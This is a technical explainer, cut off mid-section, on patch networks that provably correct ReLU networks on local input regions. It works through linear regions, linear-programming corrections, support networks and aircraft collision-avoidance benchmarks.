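# Patch networks that correct a neural network on local input regions

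## What a patch is, and the terms it rests on

A patch network is a small neural network that engineers add to a trained one to correct its outputs on a limited set of inputs. The original network's weights don't change. When an input needs correcting, the patch adds an amount to the original network's output that makes the result acceptable. It should add zero on all other inputs.

The technique belongs to neural network repair, which corrects faults found in trained networks. Retraining a large network with the failures added to the data can take days or weeks, and it requires the original training data, which the owner may have lost or had to delete. Fine-tuning, or further training on the failures alone, avoids both problems but tends to make the network less accurate on other inputs. Repair researchers call this loss drawdown and measure it as accuracy on unrelated inputs before the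 repair minus accuracy after it. When Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned a small aircraft-control network, it misclassified 650 of the 5,466 test points it had previously classified correctly. Neither retraining nor fine-tuning provides proof of how the network will behave on untested inputs.

Patching aims for a proof that covers every point in an infinite set of inputs. Such a proof requires an exact description of what the network computes, which one common type of network allows.

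### Linear regions

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed activation function to the result, z. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, z). A unit is active when z is positive, and it then outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.

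For all inputs that activate the same set of units, the network computes a single affine function cx + d, because each max reduces to either 0 or its weighted sum. These inputs form a linear region. The whole network is a continuous function made of linear pieces. Conversely, any continuous function with finitely many linear pieces can be computed by a ReLU network.

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, use an example small enough to draw. It has two inputs and two hidden units:

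y = max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂), with z₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 and z₂ = 2x₁ − x₂.

The inputs range over the unit square. The line z₁ = 0 runs from (1, 0) to (0, 0.5), the line z₂ = 0 runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and they cross at (0.2, 0.4). Together they cut the square into four linear regions.

| Active units | Corners of the region | y on the region | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | (0.2, 0.4), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 1) | 3x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 3, at (1, 1) |
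| first only | (0.2, 0.4), (0.5, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0.5) | x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 | 1.5, at (0.5, 1) |
| second only | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.2, 0.4) | 2x₁ − x₂ | 2, at (1, 0) |
| neither | (0, 0), (0.2, 0.4), (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

Real networks have far more. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, the expected number grows on the order of mⁿ for m units and an n-dimensional input set. With 300 units and five inputs, that is about 10¹², ignoring constant factors.

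### Polytopes, specifications and violations

Each linear region is a convex polytope (a bounded set with flat sides and no dents) because, inside the region, the condition that a unit is active is one linear inequality on the input.

A polytope can be described by a list of inequalities or a list of vertices. For example, the region where both units are active consists of the points with x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1 and 2x₁ ≥ x₂. Given the vertices instead, the polytope is the set of all their weighted averages (their convex hull). The choice of description matters much more in high dimensions than in two, because a cube in m dimensions has 2m inequalities and 2ᵐ vertices. For a 784-pixel image, that is 1,568 inequalities and roughly 10²³⁶ vertices. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) points out that no general polynomial-time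 method is known for converting either description into the other. The inequalities for a linear region are easy to obtain because each hidden unit supplies one, but the vertices are harder to compute.

An affine function on a polytope reaches its largest and smallest values at the vertices. So if the polytope lies within one linear region of the network and the acceptable outputs form a convex set, checking the vertices is enough to verify every point inside. It is not enough when the polytope spans more than one region. Tao and colleagues show this with a one-input network whose output should stay between 0 and 0.4 for inputs from 1.5 to 3. After a repair at the two endpoints, the outputs there are 0.35 and 0.4, but the output at input 2 is 0.532.

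A specification is a pair of sets, where every input in the first must give an output in the second. Fu and Li require the first set to be a union of linear regions and the second to be a convex polytope, so that the vertex argument applies. For a classifier, "every input here belongs to class k" fits this form, because it means that output k is at least as large as each of the others. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, allow any input set in the definition but work mostly with local robustness. In a local robustness specification, the first set contains all inputs that differ from a given x₀ by at most r in each coordinate, and the network must assign all of them the class it assigns to x₀.

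In the example, the specification is that y lies in [0, 2] for every input in the unit square. The table shows one violating region, where both units are active. Most points in that region still meet the specification. The output exceeds 2 only where 3x₁ + x₂ > 3, a triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2/3, 1). The triangle covers a sixth of the square, while the region covers 55 per cent. A correction to the whole region therefore also acts on many inputs that the network already handles properly. Fu and Li accept this. They start from a single failing input, (0.9, 0.9) with output 2.6, and move to the region around it because, they argue, a failing input almost always has infinitely many failing neighbours in the same region.

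### What changing a weight does

The example is easy to repair by hand. Lowering the weight from x₁ to the second unit from 2 to 1 makes z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The output at (1, 1) drops to 2, and the specification holds on the entire square. But the output also changes at every point where the second unit used to be active, which is three quarters of the square, even though the errors covered only one sixth. At (1, 0), for instance, the output was correct at 2 and is now 1.

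The borders have also moved, with the line z₂ = 0 shifting from x₂ = 2x₁ to x₂ = x₁. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this coupling. A single weight affects both the affine function on a region and the position of the region's edges, and in a deep network its unit may be active in regions scattered over the whole input space. Coupling also makes a good set of weights hard to find, because as a weight varies, the output at a fixed input follows a different formula each time a border crosses that input. Finding such weights is NP-hard even when only one layer may change, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

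Two methods get around this difficulty while still changing weights, and researchers often compare patches with them. PRDNN, by Sotoudeh and Thakur, uses two copies of the network. One copy has frozen weights and determines which units are active, and the other computes the output. Since the regions no longer move, the output depends linearly on the weights of any one layer in the second copy. Linear programming, which minimizes a linear quantity under linear inequalities in polynomial time, then finds the smallest sufficient change to that layer or proves that none exists.

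APRNN, from Tao and colleagues, changes a network's weights and biases, in several layers if necessary, but keeps its architecture. APRNN's linear programs include constraints that hold each unit in one state across the target polytope. This makes the network affine there, so correct outputs at the vertices guarantee correct outputs throughout the polytope.

Fu and Li's objection to weight changes applies to both methods, because limiting how much the weights change, or how many layers may change, does not limit where in the input space the outputs change. They add that PRDNN does not preserve continuity, because the affine pieces on either side of a border no longer have to meet.

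### The patch and the demands on it

Fu and Li's own method, REASSURE, leaves the original function f alone and adds a second one:

f̂(x) = f(x) + h(x).

Here h is the patch network. On the violating region it equals an affine correction, which a linear program computes, and a second component, the support network, brings it down to zero just outside. Since h is itself a ReLU network, so is the sum. If A is the violating region, a good repair has to meet four demands:

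- The specification holds at every point of A, including points that nobody has tested.
- On any linear region that does not touch A, f̂ and f are identical.
- A region that touches A and met the specification before still meets it.
- The largest difference between f̂ and f, taken over the whole input domain, is as small as possible.

Fu and Li also want the procedure to find a repair whenever one exists, to run in polynomial time, and to return a continuous piecewise linear function.

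Continuity explains why the third demand is weaker than the second. One would like the neighbours of A to stay exactly as they were, but the example rules that out. The violating region shares two edges with its neighbours, one from (0.2, 0.4) to (1, 0) and one from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.5, 1). If the neighbours did not change at all, a continuous patch would have to be zero along both edges. The edges point in different directions, so an affine function that vanishes on both of them vanishes everywhere and corrects nothing. Some change must therefore spill over the border, and the most one can ask is that it breaks nothing there. (The second demand is empty in this tiny network, since all four regions meet at (0.2, 0.4).)

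The fourth requirement concerns the change in outputs rather than weights. No repair of the example can score below 1, because the output at (1, 1) has to fall from 3 to at most 2. The hand-made weight change scores exactly 1 and leaves every neighbouring region correct. On both counts it is as good as any patch could be, and its only drawback is how far its effects reach.

Researchers disagree about whether a short reach is always desirable. Sotoudeh and Thakur, and later Tao and colleagues, want a repair on some inputs to carry over to similar ones elsewhere, for example from one fog-blurred digit to the next. They call the gain in accuracy on such inputs generalization and count it as a merit of the method. Fu and Li use the term more narrowly, to mean that a repair also fixes other failing inputs nearby, for instance in the same linear region. A patch confined to A can generalize in Fu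 and Li's sense, but it cannot fix a similar error in a distant region without violating the second demand.

With REASSURE, Fu and Li were the first to state the idea as a sum with guarantees, though their own claim is that REASSURE is the first sound and complete repair method for ReLU networks. Kauschke and colleagues, whose earlier work Sotoudeh and Thakur mention, had already left the original network intact. They trained one model to predict when an image classifier would err and another to handle those cases, but they did not treat whole polytopes of inputs.

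PatchPro, a later variant by Chi and colleagues, keeps the sum but replaces both of its parts. It trains each patch by gradient descent until a verification program can prove the property, whereas REASSURE solves for an affine function. PatchPro also replaces the support network with an indicator, a test outside the network that checks whether the input lies in a patched set.

### ACAS Xu and HCAS

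Much of the testing in this field uses networks that issue advisories to help an aircraft avoid another one. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) scores each possible advisory in each encounter, and its designers computed those scores as a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw table takes hundreds of gigabytes. Even a horizontal version thinned out by a factor of about 180 exceeds 2 GB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Neural networks can compress the table enough to fit, but they occasionally give wrong advisories, which can turn the aircraft towards the other one.

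ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. The benchmark consists of 45 ReLU networks, each with 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) lists the five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the two speeds. The five outputs stand for clear of conflict and for weak or strong turns to either side, and the advisory is the one with the lowest value, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). The benchmark's ten properties come from *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verification program and tested it on the prototype system. One network, N₂,₉, violates the eighth property, and both PRDNN and APRNN have been used to repair it.

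HCAS, or HorizontalCAS, is a simplified open-source relative of ACAS X. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built it because parts of ACAS X were not public. They held both aircraft's speeds constant, which leaves three inputs: range, bearing and relative heading. HCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and remaining time before the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 units and about 3,000 parameters, and HCAS chooses the advisory with the highest output.

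Fu and Li required one of these networks to advise "strong right" whenever the intruder is near and approaching from the left. They found 87 violating linear regions in the box of inputs that meet this condition.

HCAS is still used as a test case. Christensen and colleagues pair its networks with a lookup table that stores the inputs on which the network errs and overrides its advisory there. This also leaves the weights unchanged, but their guarantee covers only the points of a grid, whereas a patch must also be correct at the points between them.

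## Finding the violating region and computing a correction for it

A repair can start from a single failing input or from a specification that the network violates. In both cases, Fu and Li describe each violating linear region by inequalities, then solve a linear program for the affine function to add there. When the repair starts from a specification, they first search for all the regions that violate it.

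### From a failing input to its region

Run the network on the failing input x̃. For each hidden unit, record the weighted sum z and its gradient ∇z, the list of rates at which z changes with each input. Backpropagation, the routine that training already uses, supplies the gradients. As long as no unit switches state, z is an affine function of the input, so its value and gradient at one point determine it throughout the region:

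z(x) = z(x̃) + ∇z(x̃) · (x − x̃).

A unit that is active at x̃ contributes the inequality z(x) ≥ 0, and an inactive one contributes z(x) ≤ 0. The region is the set of all points in the input domain that satisfy all these inequalities. Fu and Li take this result from *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019), which is about the areas where a network's derivatives provably stay constant.

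At (0.9, 0.9), where the example network outputs 2.6, the two units give:

- z₁ = 1.7 with gradient (1, 2), so 1.7 + (x₁ − 0.9) + 2(x₂ − 0.9) ≥ 0, which simplifies to x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1.
- z₂ = 0.9 with gradient (2, −1), so 0.9 + 2(x₁ − 0.9) − (x₂ − 0.9) ≥ 0, which simplifies to 2x₁ ≥ x₂.

The unit square adds the bounds 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, so six inequalities define the region where both units are active.

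The formula also works for deeper layers. Suppose the example had a second layer containing a unit with z₃ = max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂) − 1. At (0.9, 0.9) its value is −0.2. Both first-layer units are active there, so its gradient is (1, 2) − (2, −1) = (−1, 3) and its inequality is −x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 2. Where only the first of them is active, z₃ equals x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, and the line z₃ = 0 runs in a different direction. The two lines meet at (0.4, 0.8), on the border z₂ = 0, so the full boundary z₃ = 0 bends there. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) calls such a boundary a bent hyperplane. The formula ignores the bend, but the region is still correct because the second first-layer unit's own inequality already excludes every input beyond it.

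### Removing redundant inequalities

An inequality is redundant if the others imply it. Here x₂ ≥ 0 is redundant, since it follows from x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1. The network that later confines the patch grows with the number of inequalities, so redundant ones are worth deleting.

Gaines and Bi test each inequality with one linear program. Write the inequality as w · x ≤ t and loosen it to w · x ≤ t + 1. Then maximize w · x subject to the loosened inequality and all the others. If the maximum exceeds t, the inequality was holding the region back and has to stay. If not, it can go. The loosened version remains in the program only to keep the maximum finite, and any positive amount would do in place of 1. (The signs of the objective and the constraints in Gaines and Bi's appendix don't match. The version given here is consistent.)

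In the example, loosening x₁ ≤ 1 to x₁ ≤ 2 lets x₁ rise to 2, so that inequality stays. Loosening x₂ ≥ 0 to x₂ ≥ −1 changes nothing, because the other inequalities still keep x₂ at 0 or above, so x₂ ≥ 0 is deleted. The inequality x₁ ≥ 0 is also redundant, because the smallest x₁ in the region is 0.2. Four inequalities remain, one for each side. Each redundant inequality must be deleted before the next test. Otherwise, if two units supplied the same inequality, each would look redundant because of the other, and deleting both would leave the region open on that side.

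In practice, this can remove most of the inequalities. An HCAS network has 125 hidden units and so gives 125 inequalities per region, of which Fu and Li kept an average of 3.28. That average is below four, the minimum number of faces for a bounded region in three dimensions, so the limits of the input box must close off some of these regions.

### Searching for all violating regions

For a specification, Fu and Li ran DISCO, an enumeration method that Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021), in *DISCO Verification*, built to split one verification problem into many linear ones. It works through the network unit by unit:

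1. Start with a list of the inequalities that define the specification's input set D.
2. Take the next hidden unit and write its weighted sum as an affine function of the input. This is possible because the list already fixes the state of every earlier unit.
3. Check by linear programming whether the inputs on the list include any that activate the unit and any that don't. If only one state is possible, add its inequality to the list. If both are, copy the list and continue with one copy for each state.
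4. After the last unit, each list describes the part of one linear region that lies in D.
5. The network is affine on each part, so maximize each linear condition of the specification over it. If a maximum exceeds its limit, the region violates the specification.

In the example, the first unit splits the unit square in two and the second splits each half again. Step 5 then picks out the one violating region.

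Every branch of this search leads to at least one region, because every list describes at least one input. The number of linear programs is therefore at most twice the number of units times the number of regions in D. The branches are independent, so they can run in parallel, and the finished list of regions can be reused to check other properties on the same inputs. In Girard-Satabin and colleagues' tests on small synthetic tasks, such as multiplying numbers or detecting an obstacle in an image, checking region by region always gave the same result as checking the whole network at once.

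Gaines and Bi search outwards from a starting region instead. Their redundancy test identifies the region's facets, the flat sides it shares with its neighbours. Crossing a facet switches exactly one unit, so reversing that unit's state gives the neighbouring region. The search adds each new neighbour to a queue and repeats until the queue is empty. This suits a repair that begins with a failing input, but the search must also pass through regions that satisfy the specification, because violating regions can form separate clusters and a search confined to violating regions would never leave the first cluster.

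Fu and Li assume that D consists of whole linear regions, but a box that an engineer draws around some inputs will usually cut through regions at its edges. The simplest solution is to keep the box's inequalities and repair the overlap of A and D, which is still a convex polytope on which the network is affine.

Repairing all of A would impose the specification on inputs it doesn't cover, and would often require larger changes to the output. If the example's specification applied only where x₁ ≤ 0.8, its overlap with A would have corners (0.2, 0.4), (0.5, 1), (0.8, 1) and (0.8, 0.1). The largest output there is 2.4, and the correction −f(x)/6 reduces it to 2 while changing no output by more than 0.4. Correcting all of A requires a change of 1.

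### How many regions and facets trained networks have

The cost of the search depends on the number of regions, which no efficient method can predict in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large class of counting problems that researchers believe have no polynomial-time solution. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard, so under standard assumptions no polynomial-time method can estimate the count to within an exponential factor.

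The number of regions also depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in use. Their example network has six hidden units and computes a function with three linear pieces. Counted by which units are active, it has five regions, or seven if those with no area are included. The count by active units is the relevant one for patching because the procedure above treats two neighbouring regions as separate even when the network computes the same affine function on both.

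Gaines and Bi trained small networks to separate three clusters of random points and then counted the regions by listing every one. The table shows their average counts for networks with four hidden layers of 16 units. For comparison, the third column gives the number of regions in a network with all 64 units in a single hidden layer. A formula from 1943 gives that number exactly, as the sum of the binomial coefficients "64 choose i" for i from 0 to the number of inputs.

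| Inputs | Regions, four layers of 16 | Regions, one layer of 64 | Average facets per region | Upper bound on that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,128 | 2,081 | 3.94 | 4 |
| 3 | 54,900 | 43,745 | 5.91 | 6 |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 7.85 | 8 |
| 5 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million | 9.80 | 10 |

Each additional input multiplies the number of regions in the four-layer networks by 8 to 26, but spreading the units over four layers changes the number comparatively little. These trained networks don't have exponentially more regions than shallow ones, although deep networks can in principle. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. For networks with random weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of units, however many layers they occupy.

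The one-layer formula therefore gives a reasonable first estimate for other networks. It gives about 326,000 regions for an HCAS network, with 125 units and three inputs, and about 2 × 10¹⁰ for an ACAS Xu network, with 300 units and five inputs. The ACAS Xu figure is about 4,000 times the largest average number of regions in Gaines and Bi's searches, the largest of which took up to twelve hours on 32 processors. Listing all the regions of such a network is infeasible, so the specification's input set has to be small enough to contain only a manageable number of them.

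The number of facets is much easier to bound. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, the regions of a network with n inputs have at most 2n facets on average, whatever the network's width and depth. Let R be the number of regions and S the number of facets. Each facet belongs to two regions, so the average is 2S/R, and the bound is equivalent to S ≤ nR. Removing one unit from the last layer leaves R′ regions and S′ facets. Suppose that when the unit is put back, the unit's border consists of B flat pieces that meet along E ridges.

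- Each piece cuts one region in two, so R = R′ + B.
- Each piece is also a new facet, and each ridge cuts an old facet in two, so S = S′ + B + E.
- Assume that the claim holds for the smaller network, which gives S′ ≤ nR′, and for the border, which has one dimension fewer, giving E ≤ (n − 1)B.
- Then S ≤ nR′ + B + (n − 1)B = n(R′ + B) = nR.

The bound explains why so few inequalities survive in HCAS, where 2n is only 6. It is much less helpful for images. With 784 pixels, 2n is 1,568, but each hidden unit supplies at most one facet, and many small classifiers have fewer than 1,568 hidden units. Gaines and Bi also prove that every region has at least as many facets as there are inputs or first-layer units, whichever is fewer. Every region of an image network with 256 first-layer units therefore has at least 256 facets.

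The regions that matter for repair may also be more complicated than average. Gaines and Bi examined networks trained on house prices, handwritten digits and small photographs, using only the last few layers for the two image sets. In all three cases, regions containing training data tended to have more than 2n facets.

### The smallest affine correction

On the violating region A the network is affine, so f(x) = Fx + g for some matrix F and vector g. The specification allows outputs y that satisfy aᵢ · y ≤ bᵢ for each of its conditions i. Fu and Li look for a correction p(x) = cx + d that solves this problem:

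minimize, over c and d, the largest value of |p(x)| for x in A,

subject to f(x) + p(x) being an allowed output for every x in A.

Here |p(x)| stands for the largest change to any single output. The problem has infinitely many conditions, one set for every x. But since f and p are both affine on A, it is enough to impose the conditions at its vertices. If v₁, …, v_N are the vertices of A and H is a bound on the change, the problem becomes a linear program:

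minimize H

subject to −H ≤ cvₛ + d ≤ H in every output, for every vertex vₛ,

and aᵢ · (f(vₛ) + cvₛ + d) ≤ bᵢ for every vertex vₛ and every condition i.

The unknowns are H, c and d. Everything else is a known number, so each line is linear.

In the example, the vertices (0.2, 0.4), (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) have outputs 0, 1.5, 3 and 2. After the correction, all four outputs must lie between 0 and 2. The output at (1, 1) must therefore fall by at least 1, so H must be at least 1.

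The preprint of Fu and Li's paper prints −x₁/2 − x₂/2 as the solution. This correction fails. At (0.2, 0.4) it changes the output from 0 to −0.3, which breaks the lower limit. The output is negative throughout the triangle with corners (0.2, 0.4), (1/3, 1/3) and (2/7, 4/7), where the original network was correct. A correction that does work is

p(x) = 1/2 − x₁/2 − x₂.

The correction changes the output on A to 5x₁/2 − 1/2, which equals 0, 0.75, 2 and 2 at the four vertices. No output changes by more than 1, so the correction is optimal. The method is sound, and only the printed numbers are wrong.

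| Correction | Output at (0.2, 0.4) | at (0.5, 1) | at (1, 1) | at (1, 0) | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| −x₁/2 − x₂/2 (as printed) | −0.3 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1/2 − x₁/2 − x₂ | 0 | 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/3 − x₁ − x₂/3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 3/2 − 5x₁/2 | 1 | 1.75 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5/2 − 3x₁ − x₂ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

### Avoiding the vertices

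Listing a region's vertices is easy for HCAS, since a three-dimensional region with six facets has at most eight. It is infeasible for images because the pixel box has 2⁷⁸⁴ vertices, but linear programming duality makes it possible to work from the region's inequalities alone.

Take one condition of the specification, a · y ≤ b. After the correction it must hold for every x in A:

a · (Fx + g + cx + d) ≤ b.

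Move everything that doesn't involve x to the right:

u · x ≤ b − a · (g + d), where u = (F + c)ᵀa.

The vector u depends linearly on the unknown c. Now let w₁ · x ≤ t₁, …, w_K · x ≤ t_K be the inequalities that define A, and suppose there are multipliers λ₁, …, λ_K, none of them negative, such that

λ₁w₁ + … + λ_K w_K = u.

Multiplying each inequality of A by its λ and adding them up gives, for every x in A,

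u · x = λ₁(w₁ · x) + … + λ_K(w_K · x) ≤ λ₁t₁ + … + λ_K t_K.

So the condition holds on the whole region if

λ₁t₁ + … + λ_K t_K ≤ b − a · (g + d).

The test also succeeds whenever the condition holds. By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, the smallest sum λ₁t₁ + … + λ_K t_K over all valid multipliers equals the largest value of u · x on A, so suitable multipliers exist.

The condition "for every x in A" becomes one vector equation, one inequality and the requirement that no λ be negative. These are all jointly linear in the λs, c and d, because the wₖ and tₖ are fixed. The limits on the size of the change work the same way. The limit pⱼ(x) ≤ H needs its own nonnegative multipliers, with the weighted sum of the wₖ equal to cⱼ and the same weighted sum of the tₖ at most H − dⱼ, where cⱼ and dⱼ are the row of c and the entry of d for output j. The limit −pⱼ(x) ≤ H needs another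 set, with −cⱼ replacing cⱼ and H + dⱼ replacing H − dⱼ.

For a ten-class image classifier with 784 pixels, the specification "every input here belongs to class k" has nine conditions, and the ten outputs have two size limits each. Each of these 29 constraints needs one multiplier for each of the pixel box's 1,568 inequalities, which makes 45,472 multipliers. Each hidden unit whose inequality is kept adds 29 more. With the 7,851 unknowns in c, d and H, the program has about 53,000 unknowns before any hidden units are counted. That is large but ordinary, and it avoids a program over the box's 2⁷⁸⁴ vertices, which would be impossible to solve.

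In the example, the corrected output on A is 5x₁/2 − 1/2. Applying the multiplier 5/2 to x₁ ≤ 1 gives 5x₁/2 ≤ 5/2, so the output is at most 2. Applying the multipliers 1/2 to x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1 and 1 to 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then adding the results, gives 5x₁/2 ≥ 1/2, so the output is at least 0. These bounds prove the specification for every point of A without using its vertices.

### Correcting through the outputs

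An appendix to Fu and Li's paper describes a method that takes less computation and builds the correction from the network's outputs rather than directly from its inputs. It replaces f(x) on A with T(f(x)), where T is an affine map. The specification must have the form l ≤ Py ≤ u, which bounds one weighted sum of the outputs for each row of the matrix P.

1. For each row, find the smallest value α and the largest value β that the weighted sum takes on A. This requires two linear programs whose only unknown is x, and they use the region's inequalities directly.
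2. If the range from α to β exceeds the row's limits, choose a scale v₁ and a shift v₂ so that v₁t + v₂ maps the range inside them. Sending each end of the range to the nearest allowed value does this with the least change.
3. Convert the changes in the weighted sums back into changes in the outputs themselves.

In the example there is one output, with range 0 to 3 and limits 0 and 2. The scale is 2/3 and the shift is 0, so the correction is −f(x)/3 = 1/3 − x₁ − x₂/3. Its largest change is again 1. (In the appendix, the second formula for v₂ has its sign reversed, so anyone who implements the method should check where the ends of the range land.)

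The last step requires the rows of P to be linearly independent, because otherwise the changes to different rows could be incompatible. Classification meets this condition because, for ten classes, the nine differences between output k and the other outputs are linearly independent. These differences have only lower limits, so raising them all far enough takes nine linear programs with 784 unknowns each, instead of one with 53,000.

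Fu and Li argue that computing the correction from the network's outputs is as good as solving the general problem. This is true only if F has full column rank, which means that different inputs in A always give different outputs. A network with fewer outputs than inputs, such as a 784-pixel classifier with ten outputs, cannot meet that condition. The two-input example also fails it, because the method can only produce multiples of f plus a constant and so cannot find 1/2 − x₁/2 − x₂. The correction it does find there is still as small as possible. When each output has its own limits, α and β determine the minimum size of any repair, and the method's correction is that size. This argument doesn't cover classification specifications, because they compare outputs with one another.

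### Completeness and minimality

The linear program for a region always has a solution if the specification allows at least one output. For any allowed output y₀, the correction p(x) = y₀ − f(x) is affine on A because f is, and it makes the corrected network output y₀ everywhere on A. This is the core of Fu and Li's completeness proof. The last row of the table above shows this correction with y₀ = 1.5. That constant disrupts the example least, but it still changes outputs by up to 1.5 and makes them independent of the input throughout the region. The correction is useful as a guarantee that the linear program has a solution to improve on.

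Methods that change weights don't have this guarantee. PRDNN can fail because no change to the chosen layer is enough. Tao and colleagues keep their program linear by using constraints stricter than the specification, so the program may have no solution even when a repair exists.

However, completeness does not limit the number of regions. Correcting one region takes polynomial time if the program avoids the vertices, but the number of violating regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

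Fu and Li's minimality theorem compares their repair only with networks that remain linear on the region. This restriction makes no difference in the running example, because no repair of any kind can keep the largest output change below 1, but it can matter when there are several outputs. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂, 0) on the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1, and the allowed outputs form the tetrahedron with corners (½, ½, ¼), (−½, −½, ¼), (½, −½, −¼) and (−½, ½, −¼). A change of ½ can bring the output at each corner of the square into the tetrahedron, but only by moving it to one particular corner of the tetrahedron. No affine function can send all four outputs to their targets, and the best one changes some output by ¾. Cutting the square along a diagonal and correcting each triangle separately requires a change of only ½.

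Even among affine corrections, the smallest one need not be unique. Three valid corrections in the table have a largest change of 1, as does every weighted average of them. They are not equally good: 3/2 − 5x₁/2 raises the output at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to 1, although 0 was already acceptable, while 1/2 − x₁/2 − x₂ leaves the output unchanged at two of the four vertices. The objective measures only the largest change, so a solver may return any of them. A second linear program can choose among them by fixing H at its minimum and minimizing the total change over the vertices. In the example, this selects 1/2 − x₁/2 − x₂, with a total of 1.75.

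## Confining the correction to its region

The correction p is affine, so it is defined at every input, not only on the violating region A. Adding p = 1/2 − x₁/2 − x₂ to the example network everywhere would raise the output at (0, 0) from 0 to 0.5, although 0 was acceptable there. The patch therefore needs a second part that switches the correction off outside A. A ReLU network can't do this by multiplying p by a function that is 1 on A and falls to 0 outside it, because the product of two sloping functions is curved and a ReLU network computes only piecewise linear functions. Fu and Li get a similar effect by subtraction.

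### The support network

Suppose A consists of the inputs that satisfy m inequalities, w₁ · x ≤ t₁ up to w_m · x ≤ t_m. The slack of inequality i is sᵢ(x) = tᵢ − wᵢ · x. It is zero or positive when the inequality holds and negative when it fails. For each inequality, Fu and Li use a pair of ReLU units:

max(0, γsᵢ + 1) − max(0, γsᵢ).

If sᵢ ≥ 0, both units are active and the difference is 1. If sᵢ ≤ −1/γ, both are inactive and the difference is 0. Between these values, only the first unit is active, and the difference rises linearly from 0 to 1 with slope γ.

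A further unit adds up the pairs and applies a threshold:

g(x) = max(0, sum of the m pairs − m + 1).

The support network g equals 1 when all the inequalities hold, since the sum is then m. If any inequality fails by 1/γ or more, the sum is at most m − 1 and g = 0. The thin shell where g lies between 0 and 1, called the transition layer, lies entirely outside A.

In the running example, four inequalities define the region where both units are active. Two, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, hold throughout the unit square, so their pairs always contribute 1 and we can omit them. The other two have slacks z₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 and z₂ = 2x₁ − x₂, which are the weighted sums that the network's hidden units compute.

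### From the support network to the patch

The patch combines p and g through two more ReLU units per output:

h = max(0, p + Kg − K) − max(0, −p + Kg − K).

The constant K must be at least |p(x)| in every output, for every x in the input domain. Because p is affine, its extremes over a box are easy to compute. In the example, p ranges from 1/2 at (0, 0) to −1 at (1, 1), so K = 1.

- On A, g = 1, so h = max(0, p) − max(0, −p) = p. The full correction applies.
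- Where g = 0, h = max(0, p − K) − max(0, −p − K). Both terms are zero because |p| ≤ K.
- In the transition layer, each output's correction moves towards zero by K(1 − g) and stops when it gets there.

With γ = 10, the formulas give the following values at three inputs:

| Input | g | p | h | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9), inside A | 1 | −0.85 | −0.85 | 2.6 | 1.75 |
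| (0.47, 0.97), just outside | 0.7 | −0.705 | −0.405 | 1.41 | 1.005 |
| (0.5, 0.2), further outside | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

At (0.47, 0.97), z₂ is −0.03, so its pair gives 0.7 and the correction shrinks by 0.3. The patch changes the output from 1.41 to 1.005, although both values are acceptable. With γ = 100, the transition layer is ten times thinner, so g is 0 at this input and the output stays at 1.41.

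The correction changes only one of the example's three neighbouring regions, the one across z₂ = 0. It can be rewritten as p = −z₁/2, so it is zero along the whole border z₁ = 0. Beyond that border, p grows at half the rate of the violation, while the amount subtracted grows at ten times that rate, which removes the correction entirely. In the region across z₂ = 0, the original output is z₁ and the patched output lies between z₁/2 and z₁, so it stays between 0 and 2.

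### A smaller patch, and the depth it needs

Fu and Li's formula uses more units than it has to. Let V(x) be the total violation at x, the sum of max(0, −sᵢ(x)) over all the inequalities. Then

g(x) = max(0, 1 − γV(x)).

To see why, note that pair i falls short of 1 by γ max(0, −sᵢ), up to a maximum of 1. If no pair has reached that maximum, the shortfalls add up to γV. If one has, both expressions for g are zero. The patch can then do without g altogether:

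h = max(0, p − KγV) − max(0, −p − KγV).

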